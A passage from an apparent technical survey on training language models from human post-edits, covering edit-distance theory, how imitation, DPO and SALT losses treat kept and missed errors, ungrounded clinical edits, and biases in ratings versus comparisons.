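A learner that assumes the editor chose from all possible texts is in the first situation. The damage is limited, because the learner can still correctly infer that the editor preferred y' to the draft. In the second situation, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot then learns the opposite of what the person wants. The sizes of these losses depend on the simulated grids and randomly drawn options, so they don't carry over to text.

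The safest assumption is that the editor chose only between y and y'. Jeon and colleagues call this kind of feedback an improvement, and coactive learning treats edits the same way. Under this assumption we lose some information, but we don't infer that the editor rejected texts they never considered.

The learner can also keep all the texts as options and subtract the editor's effort from each reward. If the effort is 0.5 for smoothing the summary and 4 for rewriting it, one edit raises the learner's belief that the editor likes detail only from 50% to 51%. The developer would have to estimate these effort values, perhaps from how long people take to make edits of different sizes.

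### When edit distance defines quality

Misra and colleagues make more specific assumptions about how people edit, which lets them give guarantees for several ways of training a language model. A developer first trains a model on logged drafts and corrected texts. The model then serves users, and its loss on each output is the edit distance between that output and the user's corrected version. The aim is to keep the total loss low.

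In this theory, the ideal model minimizes the expected edit distance plus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Errors that users never notice add nothing to the edit distance. If every user edits like the hurried editor, the ideal model favors a fluent summary that falsely reports rising sales, which gets no edits, over a clumsy but accurate one, which gets 15 word edits.

The theory makes two main assumptions about users. The first is a balance equation:

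q(y' | x, y) / q(y | x, y') = π(y' | x) / π(y | x),

where q is the probability that a user turns one text into another and π is the probability that the ideal model writes a text. If the ideal model writes version A four times as often as version B, users must turn B into A four times as readily as they turn A into B. The second assumption is that, whatever the draft, users have at least some probability γ of turning it into the ideal model's most likely output.

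Anchoring alone does not violate the balance equation, because an editor can be equally reluctant to make a change in either direction. The equation fails when a change takes more effort in one direction than in the other. Deleting a sentence takes a second, but adding a missing one requires noticing the gap and finding the fact. Suppose the summary is equally good with or without the sentence on the dividend, but 10% of users delete it when it is there and 1% add it when it isn't. The balance equation would then imply that the ideal model is ten times as likely to produce the version without the sentence as the version with it.

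Missed errors violate the second assumption. Hurried editors never change "rose" to "fell" or "fell" to "rose", so they never replace the other version with the one the ideal model favours, and γ is zero.

How much this matters depends on the training method. If the model imitates the corrected texts, the guarantee depends on how much editing narrows the gap between the original model and the ideal one. Misra and colleagues measure this gap on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and prove that editing shrinks it to at most 1 − γ times its original size. If the gap is 0.5 and γ is 0.3, the gap for the corrected texts is at most 0.35. More edits of the original model's drafts do not lower this limit, but edits of the newly trained model's drafts could reduce the gap to about 0.25. If γ is zero, there may be no progress. For prose, γ is bound to be small, because it is the chance of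 producing one particular text, and even experts seldom gave identical fluent corrections of a single sentence.

If the model instead learns to prefer y' to y, the guarantee no longer depends on γ, so small improvements need not limit the final result. But the pairs have to cover the differences between good and bad models, and the hurried editor's pairs never contrast "rose" with "fell".

The proof also implicitly assumes that there is no anchoring. One step treats the observed pairs of drafts and corrected texts as if each corrected text were a fresh sample from the ideal model. Given the balance equation, this is true only if the corrected text does not depend on the draft. The proof could avoid this step by measuring coverage on the observed pairs directly. The guarantee would then be weaker for anchored editors, whose pairs seldom contain large differences.

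The third method trains a model to predict the edit distance and then trains the language model to keep the prediction low. Its guarantee holds without either assumption about users, though the original model must produce good outputs often enough. But because the method minimizes edit distance, it can succeed completely while the language model makes errors that nobody notices.

### Editors who fix everything and editors who fix a little

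Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods on the summary and email tasks that Gao and colleagues had used, again with a language model as the user. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy all of their preferences for that kind of document, while a "weak" user satisfied only a random selection each time. The trained models then wrote 200 new texts for a strong user. The table shows the average edit distance divided by output length, so lower is better.

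| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate y' | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer y' to y | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation reduced the editing of summaries by 43% when the training data came from a strong user, but by less than 2% when it came from a weak one. Preference training worked better than imitation on the weak user's edits, as the theory predicts. The theory doesn't explain why preference training on the strong user's edits made summaries worse than no training. Part of the reason may be that some trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, although the researchers trimmed the repetitions. Combining the two methods worked best for summaries but not reliably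 for emails. Each figure is an average of only three runs. The researchers did not test the method based on predicted edit distance because it was hard to implement.

A fourth approach kept several trained models and gradually chose the one whose outputs the user edited least. It came close to the best result in most of the settings and had about the same worst case as using both methods at once. With real users, though, this rule would also favour a model whose errors are hard to see.

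The weak user resembles an editor who catches 30% of wrong figures at random, since every preference eventually appears in the data. A harder test would simulate an editor who never fixes one kind of fault. It would measure that fault separately, because an unfixed fault adds nothing to the edit distance.

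## What happens when a model is trained on corrections

The hurried editor of the retailer's summary fixed three clumsy phrases but left in the false claim that sales rose. Whether a model learns that claim from the corrected text depends on the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. One common loss trains the model to imitate the corrected text, while another trains it to prefer the corrected text to the draft.

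### Imitating the corrected text

In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees the prompt x and the beginning of the corrected text y', and training raises the probability that it gives to the next token. The loss for one text is

L = −Σ log π(y'ₜ | x, y'₍<ₜ₎),

where π is the model's probability, y'ₜ is the token at position t, and y'₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it.

The sum weights all tokens equally, whoever wrote them. The hurried editor's version has 70 words, and only "opened" and "will" are the editor's own. The other 68 come from the draft, so the model is mostly trained on what it had already written, including "rose". The words the editor deleted have no term in the sum, so the model gets no direct signal to avoid them.

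Each word adds −ln p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gives it, so improbable words add more. If the model gives "opened" a probability of 5% and "rose" a probability of 60%, they add 3.0 and 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model less strongly towards "rose", an error the editor missed, than towards "opened", but it repeats that push for every corrected text in which an editor left the same kind of error.

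In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on human corrections of machine translations, with 7,000 examples for English–German and 9,290 for English–Russian. Training made both the corrections and the uncorrected drafts more probable, and in Russian the drafts gained more. A correction and its draft overlap so much that it is hard to make one more probable without the other. The editors had also returned 57% of the Russian training drafts unchanged, so for those sentences the model was imitating the older system's output.

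### Preferring the corrected text to the draft

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of texts, here y' and y. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before training, π_ref, and computes a margin:

M = Σ log [π(y'ₜ | x, y'₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(y'ₜ | x, y'₍<ₜ₎)] − Σ log [π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)].

The first sum runs over the corrected text and the second over the draft. The loss is −log σ(βM), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant the developer chooses. The loss falls as M grows, so training makes y' more probable relative to y.

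*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyses how DPO treats the words that the two texts share. In the retailer's summary, the first edit replaces "made the opening of" in the third sentence. The 20 words before it are the same in both texts and follow the same words, so each adds the same amount to both sums and cancels exactly. "Rose" is the tenth word, so DPO neither rewards nor penalises it, whatever its probability.

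The terms for shared words after the first edit cancel only roughly. Suppose the summary also says that the finance chief joined in March, when the correct month is May. Both versions contain "March", but it comes after "opened nine stores" in y' and after "made the opening of nine stores" in y. The model's probability for "March" should depend on the retailer's report and hardly at all on how the summary describes the store openings, so the two terms nearly cancel, and the remainder does not push the model towards "May".

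The remainder may not be small, though. Fodeh and colleagues studied structured records whose preferred and rejected versions differed by a few labels. They found that a substantial part of the updates from DPO and closely related methods still went to punctuation and field names. Cancellation also applies only to the direct signal. The same parameters produce every word, so training on "opened" may unintentionally shift the probability of "rose".

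If the editor changes nothing, y' = y and the margin is always zero, so the model learns nothing from the pair under DPO. Fine-tuning still uses the draft as a target answer, even if the editor never read it.

Training on the hurried editor's pair thus mainly teaches the model to avoid three clumsy phrases. A reward model trained on many such pairs can learn to recognise edited text by its surface features. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) in effect sets models this task by having them pick the writer-edited paragraph from each LAMP pair. The cues can be very shallow. In one set of maths answers that *UNMASK* (2026) examines, answers with a stock offer to help solve the problem step by step had 23 times the odds of being preferred.

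### When the editor does fix the figure

The careful editor's pair has "fell" in y' and "rose" in y, so DPO gets a direct signal about sales. But the loss depends only on the margin, and the margin can grow while the right word becomes less probable. Suppose training lowers the probability of "fell" from 20% to 15% and that of "rose" from 60% to 20%. The change in the margin is

ln(0.15/0.20) − ln(0.20/0.60) = −0.29 + 1.10 = 0.81,

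which counts as progress. The probability that both words lost has gone elsewhere, perhaps to "increased".

Fodeh and colleagues prevent this by adding an imitation term for any word in the preferred text that the model gives a probability below a threshold (0.87 in their main experiments). This suits their data, because their preferred texts are gold-standard records. With the hurried editor's text, the extra term would bring back the problem with fine-tuning. The model gives "rose" a probability of 60%, so the term would reinforce the error, which DPO had left unchanged.

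Berger and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on real corrections. The table shows how often the trained model gave the human correction a higher average log-probability than it gave the draft. It leaves out sentences the editors didn't change.

| Training | German test sentences (%) | Russian test sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| Imitation | 61.7 | 57.2 |
| Preference | 68.3 | 62.3 |
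| Imitation, then both together | 69.3 | 68.4 |

On the Russian test sentences, only the gap between imitation alone and the combined training was statistically significant, though preference training alone also made a significant difference on the larger training set. Translation quality, which Berger and colleagues measured with automatic metrics, was also best when preference training followed imitation.

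The researchers used a variant of DPO that aims for the same margin between correction and draft on every pair. They note that when the two share a long opening, the remaining words have to supply the whole margin. A pair with one small repair therefore pushes the model hard toward that repair, whether it replaces "rose" with "fell" or "made the opening of" with "opened".

This concentration is useful when the repair matters. *DCRM* (2025) rates preference pairs more highly if they combine a large gain in quality with few differences, which describes a good minimal edit. CH-Wang and colleagues, whose annotators marked spans for the model to rewrite, found the same benefit in practice. Human judges compared the trained models' answers, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. Training on each step of the rewriting gave a rating of 1634, compared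 with 1465 for training on ordinary comparisons of two answers. Imitating the final rewritten answers gave 1377, no better than the untrained model's 1383.

The experiment used only 277 marked answers, and its results have wide margins of error. The model wrote the repairs itself, so there was little new wording for it to imitate. Success also depended on the choice of loss. Training with plain DPO on these nearly identical pairs could make the model's output collapse, and CH-Wang and colleagues got their best results with a variant designed for such pairs.

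### Giving kept and changed words different weights

A developer who has both the model's draft and the edited version can tell which words the editor kept, removed and added. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) uses this information in a loss called SALT, for sequence alignment (un)likelihood training. A standard algorithm first lines up the two texts. In the paper's example, a clinician changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The clinician has kept "patient" and "aspirin", removed "takes", "one" and "daily", and added "doesn't want to take".

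SALT raises the probability of kept and added words with the usual term, −log p. For removed words it uses −log(1 − p), which grows as the word becomes more probable, so training pushes the probability down. The developer can set separate weights for the changed and unchanged words in each text. (One printed equation applies the second term to added words as well, which contradicts the paper's own description of the method.)

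The losses treat the words of the retailer's summary as follows:

| Words | Imitation | DPO | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "opened", which the editor added | More probable | More probable | More probable |
| "made the opening of", which the editor removed | No direct effect | Less probable | Less probable |
| "rose", a missed error before the first edit | More probable | No direct effect | More probable, from both texts |
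| "March", a missed error after the first edit | More probable | Little direct effect | More probable, from both texts |

The DPO column shows the direction in which each word's own term pushes. The net result can differ, as the example with "fell" showed.

Yao and colleagues call the words that an editor keeps "human-verified information". Reinforcing those words makes sense if the editor did verify them. But the editor also kept "rose", and SALT reinforces it twice, once in the draft and once in the corrected text. A developer who doubts that editors check what they keep should give kept words a low weight, although this also protects the correct ones less.

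The data came from clinicians and medical scribes, who changed only 6% of the tokens when they edited machine-written notes in the course of their work. When Yao and colleagues compared drafts with notes that people had written independently, 46% of the tokens differed. The edited notes stayed much closer to the drafts, but anchoring may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of notes come from different sources and independent writers can choose different words for the same facts.

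SALT worked slightly better than imitation. The overlap in medical concepts between the model's notes and the clinicians' edited notes rose from 61.0% to 62.1%. It rose to 63.4% when the researchers also applied SALT to some of the model's earlier training data. The model also used 5% fewer of the words that editors had removed from the old drafts.

In another test with GPT-2, a small, old model, SALT scored 0.394 for word overlap with the edited notes, imitation 0.381, and DPO 0.379 at its better setting. Yao and colleagues suggest that DPO does badly because it penalises the whole draft, even though most of the draft's words are also in the edited note. This is only partly right, because shared words before the first edit cancel out and get no net penalty. The harm must come from the penalty on shared words after it, or from the lack of anything in DPO that keeps the preferred text probable.

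None of these scores can reveal a missed error, because the edited notes serve as the right answers.

Other methods change how much each token counts in the DPO loss. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives more weight to the tokens that differ. *TD-DPO* (2026), which aims to make a model less sycophantic in conversations about autism, does this only in the rejected text. It also gives shared tokens there a weight below 1, so they no longer cancel. With a weight of 0.5, "rose" counts fully in y' but only half in y, so the loss rewards the missed error.

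### Errors over several rounds

Developers can repeat the cycle by having editors correct the new model's drafts and training again. As a hypothetical example, suppose a long draft has ten surface errors and ten substantive ones. Editors repair 80% of the surface errors and 30% of the substantive ones, and each new model makes as many errors as the last corrected texts contained. The last column assumes that editors always catch the same three substantive errors and miss the same seven.

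| Round | Surface errors | Substantive errors, missed at random | Substantive errors, always the same ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After one round | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| After two rounds | 0.4 | 4.9 | 7 |
| After three rounds | 0.1 | 3.4 | 7 |

When misses are random, both kinds of error become rarer, but the share that are substantive rises from half to 98% after three rounds. A reader who judges the drafts by their polish would conclude that the model had almost stopped making mistakes.

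The middle column assumes the repair rate stays at 30%, which is probably too optimistic. Editors have less reason to check as drafts improve, and errors may be harder to spot in a fluent draft. If the rate fell from 30% to 20% and then 10%, five of the ten substantive errors would remain.

Whether the new model's output matches the corrected texts also depends on how it chooses words. Suppose every draft about falling sales says "rose", and editors change it to "fell" 30% of the time. A model that imitates the corrected texts perfectly gives "rose" a probability of 70%. If it samples words according to their probabilities, it will be right in 30% of drafts. If it always picks the most probable word, it will be wrong every time, as the original drafts were.

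Preference training handles random misses better. Pairs in which the editor missed the error give no direct signal about the word, so the only direct signal comes from the 30% that contain the repair, all of which favour "fell". This matches the result from coactive learning that random lapses do less damage than systematic ones. Preference training fails if some editors change a correct "fell" to "rose", or if nobody ever notices the error.

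The last column may become more relevant as models replace human editors. For example, *North Small Translate* (2026) describes human post-edits as scarce and hard to scale, so it uses a stronger language model to edit the translations that serve as training targets. A single model that cannot recognise a kind of error is likely to miss it in every text, whereas human editors differ in what they overlook.

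### Facts that the model never received

Even a perfect correction can be a bad training example if it relies on information the model wasn't given. Suppose an editor who follows the retail trade adds to the summary of a quarterly report that sales fell "after a warehouse fire in August". This may be true and helpful, but the report doesn't mention a fire. A model trained to write such details from the report alone can only make them up.

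An edit is grounded if the information given to the model supports its content, so the sentence about the fire is ungrounded. Jeong and colleagues studied how common ungrounded edits are and how they affect training. In their 30,000 patient encounters, from more than 50 medical specialties, clinicians had edited the patient assessment and treatment plan in machine-drafted notes. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit.

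A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing ungrounded edits. One of the researchers reviewed 20 of the flagged cases and confirmed 80% of them, so an estimated 45.6% of all notes (0.57 × 0.80) contained such edits. With only 20 cases reviewed, the true rate of correct flags could be between about 56% and 94%, which puts the share of notes between 32% and 54%. Any ungrounded edits in notes the model did not flag would raise that share.

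From these notes and earlier research, Jeong and colleagues developed a taxonomy that describes each edit in three ways:

- Clinical or non-clinical: whether the edit changes medical content or only format, organisation and style. Clinical edits correct a fact, add something missing, remove something unnecessary, make a statement more specific, or change how certain it sounds.
- Grounded or ungrounded: whether the model's input supports a clinical edit.
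- Global or personal: whether most clinicians would make the edit or it reflects one person's or group's preference.

The unit is the atomic edit, the smallest change made for a single reason. Changing "antibiotics" to "vancomycin" is a clinical edit, and it is grounded if the patient's earlier notes mention vancomycin.

### A simulated editor with private knowledge

The real notes are confidential, so the researchers built a partly artificial dataset from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. For each of 5,821 hospital stays, the task was to summarise the course of treatment from the notes made before discharge. Three small open models, Gemma, Qwen and Llama, wrote the drafts. GPT-5.5 then acted as the editor, first changing each draft's medical content to match the summary a clinician had written, and then changing its style to match.

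The clinicians had often used information that was not in the notes, so the simulated edits contain real examples of private knowledge. Nurse practitioners with hospital experience reviewed 25 of the edits and found all of them reasonable.

When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the edited summaries, the output became more like what clinicians write and less faithful to the notes. They then undid the ungrounded edits and repeated the training. The table gives automatic scores for Qwen, including a test in which they undid a random half of those edits.

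| Training | Match with clinicians' medical terms (0 to 1) | Statements that the notes support | Accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 90% | 3.4 |
| All edits | 0.38 | 75% | 1.9 |
| Half of the ungrounded edits undone | 0.37 | 81% | 2.4 |
| All identified ungrounded edits undone | 0.37 | 88% | 3.3 |

Filtering out the ungrounded edits kept 93% of the gain in matching clinicians' terms and restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on all edits also made the other two models less faithful to the notes, though Gemma's accuracy rating started low and fell only slightly.

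The percentages make the filtered model look a little better than it is, because its summaries were twice as long as the untrained model's (220 words versus 109). If statements are similar in length, the unsupported material grew from about 11 words per summary to about 26 with filtering and about 69 without it.

Eight nurse practitioners also compared the summaries for ten hospital stays, with three of them judging each pair. They found the untrained model better grounded than the one trained on all edits in 80% of cases. The model trained without ungrounded edits was better in three cases, equal in six and worse in one. Ten cases is a small sample, but the result agrees with the automatic scores.

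Fine-tuning on the summaries that clinicians wrote from scratch also made all three models less faithful to the notes, so the problem is not specific to editing. It arises whenever the person writing the target text has information that the model lacks.

### What filtering can and cannot remove

A filter needs accurate labels. Jeong and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's labels for the edits with those of experts. GPT-5.5 and the experts agreed on 75% of edits for clinical versus non-clinical and on 75% to 80% for grounded versus ungrounded, but on only 52% (13 of 25) for global versus personal. The sample had almost equal numbers of global and personal edits, so guessing would have done about as well. The experts were unanimous on only 64% of these edits, which suggests that the distinction is hard for anyone to make.

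A second filter removed personal edits as well as ungrounded ones. The experts judged the resulting model better grounded than the untrained one in five cases and worse in four. It had the highest automatic faithfulness scores for Qwen and Llama, but it gained less in matching what clinicians write. Because the labels were so unreliable, the filter must have undone many useful edits and kept many that were matters of taste.

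The main findings largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the labelling and filtering in place of GPT-5.5. The two models' decisions to keep or undo an edit matched in about 82% of cases when the filter targeted only ungrounded edits, and in about 70% when it also targeted personal ones. MIMIC-III lacks some of the information that clinicians had at the time, so some edits may look ungrounded only because the supporting note is missing.

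A more important difference from real editors is that the simulated editor added every medical detail from the clinician's summary that the draft lacked, and lengthened Qwen's drafts from 107 words to 305 on average. The clinicians and scribes whom Yao and colleagues studied changed 6% of the tokens. GPT-5.5 could see the clinician's summary and had no reason to stop early, so the experiment isolates the effect of private knowledge but contains hardly any anchoring or undercorrection. Training on real edits might add fewer invented facts but preserve more of the draft's errors.

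Jeong and colleagues tested only imitation. Preference training could make ungrounded edits more harmful because it learns mainly from the small part of the text that differs between y and y', which includes the added sentence about the warehouse fire. Imitation passes on more of the draft's uncorrected errors, while preference training concentrates on what the editor added, including private facts and personal taste. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same edits with both problems present.

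Undoing an edit is also risky because it can restore an error from the draft. Suppose a draft gives the wrong dose of a drug, and a doctor corrects it from memory. If no earlier note mentions the dose, the filter treats the correction as ungrounded and puts the wrong dose back into the training text. It might be safer to leave the passage out of the loss, which SALT could do by giving those words a weight of zero. The model would then not learn the wrong dose, or learn to supply doses that the earlier notes don't mention.

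A filter also has no effect on text the editor left unchanged. The hurried editor's summary contains no ungrounded edits, so it would pass through the filter with the 12% rise in sales still in it.

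## How these biases differ from those of ratings and comparisons

A rater in a hurry would also miss the false rise in sales and give the summary 4 out of 5. Some faults in corrections may therefore come from hurried reading and have little to do with editing. Researchers can separate the effects of hurried reading from those of editing by having people judge similar outputs in more than one way.

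### The same people marking and correcting

Kreutzer and colleagues ran the closest test, using German translations of TED talks. Each of the ten participants corrected about 100 sentences, then marked about 100 others, then chose between the two methods for each of a final 100. The drafts were of similar quality throughout.

| | Marking | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences left untouched | 26.2% | 0.29% |
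| Agreement between participants | 0.201 | 0.542 |
| Participants' agreement with themselves | 0.522 | 0.820 |

The agreement scores use Krippendorff's α, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, and participants changed more than twice as many words as they marked.

Part of this gap comes from the tasks. Participants could insert a missing word when editing but could not highlight one when marking. A single mistake can also take several edits, because replacing a German noun may require changing its article and adjective. But participants found nothing to mark in 273 sentences, and when editing they left only three unchanged. Unless nearly all of those 273 had missing or misplaced words, participants must have edited many sentences that they would have accepted when marking.

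Beck and colleagues found the opposite in their greenhouse gas experiment. Having to supply the right figure made workers challenge fewer figures, probably because accepting the one on the screen was less work. For the translation students, rewriting was the whole task, and replacing a word they disliked took a few seconds. Asking for corrections can therefore make people more or less willing to object, depending on how much work an objection takes.

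People agreed more when they corrected sentences than when they marked bad words, even though a correction leaves much more room for choice. The researchers measured agreement on the share of words each person changed in a sentence, so two editors who changed different thirds of it would count as agreeing. People may also differ widely in how bad a word must be before they mark it, while every editor has to produce a sentence that reads properly. Everyone corrected first and marked later, so practice or tiredness could have affected all these results, though hardly enough to explain a fivefold difference in time.

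When participants could choose between editing and marking, they marked 62% of the sentences. The most common policy was to edit when a sentence needed words inserted or moved, and to mark when individual words were wrong. A project that lets its annotators choose will therefore collect edits and markings of different kinds of error, and a comparison of the two will partly reflect that choice.

### Too much and too little in the same sentence

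One speaker in the talks said, "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the ocean as it is now. The machine's version attached "today" to "look" instead of "the ocean". The editor then replaced the verb with "explore", turned the ocean into "seas" and changed "today" to "daily", so the corrected sentence has the speaker exploring the chemistry of the seas every day. Because the editor worked from the machine's mistaken version, Kreutzer and colleagues call this a "telephone game" effect, after the game in which players whisper a message along a line.

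This sentence contains both overcorrection and undercorrection. In terms of signal detection, overcorrection depends mainly on the editor's threshold for changing a phrase, and undercorrection on the ability to tell wrong phrases from right ones. An editor can replace a phrase they dislike without looking at the source, but to notice the misreading they have to compare the sentence with the English and think about what the speaker meant. The participants had no dictionaries and saw one sentence at a time, which made errors of meaning harder to catch than they would be in professional work.

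The number of changes is therefore a poor guide to how bad a draft was. In *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020), professional translators rated machine translations from 0 to 100, while other people corrected the same translations without seeing the ratings. In one Chinese translation, a man in a cage rubs a rusted pub instead of rusted bars. Raters gave it 33, but the repair was small, with an edit rate of 0.33. Another translation was stiff but kept the meaning. Raters gave it 73, but its editor rewrote it so thoroughly that the edit rate was 1.00. Judged by edit rate, the second translation would seem three times as bad as the first.

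Across ten language pairs, the correlation between ratings and edit rates ranged from −0.76 for Romanian–English to −0.14 for English–Japanese (−1 would be a perfect match). Some of the weak correlations may reflect chance, because each rating averages at least three people's scores, while the edit rate depends on one editor's habits. Nearly all the English–German translations were good, so there was little variation in quality for the two measures to reflect. But the examples show that ratings and edit rates also measure partly different things.

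### What goes into a score

Ratings have faults that corrections lack. Some raters are lenient, some use only part of the scale, and a number doesn't show what they were judging.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate responses by Alpaca, a small early chatbot, from 1 to 7. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, and many received a 7. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that the responses were good. Yet in direct comparisons on other prompts, people preferred Alpaca to a stronger model of the period only 34% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the same responses as the people did and gave fewer than 5% of them a 7. Without an independent measure of quality, we can't tell how far the high human ratings were deserved, but when so many responses get the top score, the ratings can't help a developer tell good responses from excellent ones.

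*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, reports a similar positivity bias among people who train simulated agents. They praise much more than they criticise, which can lead an agent to avoid its goal, presumably because reaching it would end the praise.

Leniency matters most when different raters score different outputs. Suppose one rater gives most summaries a 4 or 5 and another gives most a 2 or 3. If the lenient rater gives the false sales summary a 4 and the strict one gives an accurate summary a 3, the false summary has the higher raw score. Subtracting each rater's average (4.5 and 2.5) changes the scores to −0.5 and +0.5, so the accurate summary ranks higher. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation also corrects for raters who use only the middle of the scale. Both adjustments assume that the raters saw equally good outputs on average.

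No such adjustment corrects for what impresses raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate 900 outputs from 1 to 5 and another check the same outputs for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the request did.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed the models to answer either assertively or cautiously, then checked a sample of the answers for factual errors themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest in the assertive answers. The crowdworkers also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the cautious answers contained fewer. They tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness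 and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, although this alone doesn't establish that one caused the other.

People's general impression of a response also affects how they judge its specific qualities. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers a response that belonged to a different prompt, the crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant. They also found more factual errors in it, even though the instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

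The evidence on length is mixed. Bansal and colleagues found no real difference in length between the responses people preferred and those they rejected, but they had capped every response at 128 tokens, which left little room for lengths to differ. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to the answers' wordy, chatty style.

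### Do comparisons solve the problem?

Many projects use comparisons because it seems easier to say which of two outputs is better than to give each a number. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested this in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, using 800 English translations of German sentences. Sixteen university students rated the translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others saw them in pairs and chose the better one.

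Agreement between students was almost the same for ratings (0.23) and comparisons (0.24). It rose to 0.28 for ratings when the researchers standardised each student's scores, but they had no equivalent adjustment for comparisons. Students who made comparisons were more consistent with their own earlier answers than students who gave ratings (0.51 versus 0.40), though with so few students this difference could be due to chance.

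The ratings were also easier to learn from. The researchers trained one reward model on each kind of judgment and checked its scores against independent human translations. The rating model's scores had a rank correlation of −0.22 with the distance from those translations, compared with −0.13 for the comparison model (more negative is better). When the researchers used the reward models to train a translation system, its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons. These gains are small and come from a tiny dataset, so they don't settle which method is better at scale, but they do show that comparisons aren't automatically more reliable. Comparisons also don't show whether both translations were good or both were terrible.

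Bansal and colleagues tested whether ratings and comparisons rank outputs in the same order. They converted ratings into preferences, so that a 5 beats a 4 and two 5s tie, and checked them against direct comparisons of the same 500 pairs. The two matched in only 41% of cases, compared with about 33% if they had been unrelated.

The paper describes the remaining 60% or so as disagreement, but most of it is mild. In 45% of all pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a preference, which is bound to be common when most ratings fall in the top few points of the scale. Only 14% were reversals. Where both methods gave a preference, they agreed two thirds of the time. Pairs on which the methods disagreed also tended to be closer in quality, and people often disagreed with one another even when using the same method.

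Some of the reversals reflect different standards, though. In one case, seeing an alternative changed what people counted as a fault. People who compared two responses chose the denser one because the other was dull, while people who rated them separately marked the denser one down for being dense.

Whether people rated or compared responses also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on comparisons and one on ratings, to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the picks with another model's answers, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the picks instead, the gains were about 4 and 5 points. Each model outperformed the other when the test used the kind of feedback it was trained on, much as each parser did better on the standard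 that reviewers had made from its own output.

### What cancels and what doesn't

A simple equation shows why some of these biases are easier to remove than others. Suppose that rater i gives output y the score

rᵢ(y) = u(y) + bᵢ + c·s(y) + noise,

where u(y) is the output's quality, bᵢ is the rater's leniency, s(y) is how assertive the output is, and c is how much assertiveness impresses raters. If the same rater judges two outputs, the difference is

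rᵢ(y₁) − rᵢ(y₂) = u(y₁) − u(y₂) + c[s(y₁) − s(y₂)] + noise.

Comparing two outputs removes the effect of a rater's leniency, because a rater who adds two points to everything adds them to both outputs and the order stays the same. It doesn't remove biases that depend on the text. If assertiveness sways raters, for example, the comparison is still biased unless both outputs are equally assertive. Averaging over more raters reduces the noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of them share.

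In an edit, the error also depends on the text, because the draft sets its direction. Under the λ model, if several editors correct the same draft with the same λ, their average error is

mean of y' − mean of y* = (1 − λ)(y − mean of y*).

This bias doesn't depend on the number of editors. If editors would write 50 words on average unaided and λ = 0.4, their corrected versions of the 83-word draft of the retailer's summary will average 69.8 words, almost 20 too many.

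Using several drafts replaces y with the average of the drafts. If three models write 83, 75 and 67 words, the average is 75 and the corrected versions are still 15 words too long. The error would disappear only if the drafts were too short as often as they were too long. Varying the drafts removes the quirks of each model but leaves the habits they share, as with the two parsers. Better drafts also don't always lead to better corrected versions. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, DeepL's drafts were the best, but the corrected versions of another system's drafts scored higher on average (89.7 versus 84.5).

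Developers can correct for anchoring in edits much as they subtract a rater's average from ratings. Rearranging the λ model gives y' − y = λ(y* − y), so an editor's change is a fraction λ of the change needed to reach the unanchored answer. A developer who has estimated λ from a sample of unaided answers can therefore divide the editor's change by λ to recover the full change. The average summary above lost 13.2 words, and 13.2 / 0.4 = 33, which brings the 83-word draft back to 50. This works for a number such as length, but it can't supply a sentence that nobody wrote. It also fails where λ is zero, as with an error that every editor missed, because there is no change to scale up.

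Training the model to prefer the corrected text y' to the original y also relies on the direction of the change, not on the corrected text being ideal. Misra and colleagues point out that ordinary comparisons usually involve two independent outputs, while in an edit pair one text was made from the other. A comparison can therefore contain two quite different answers, which an anchored edit pair seldom does.

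### When the draft is out of date

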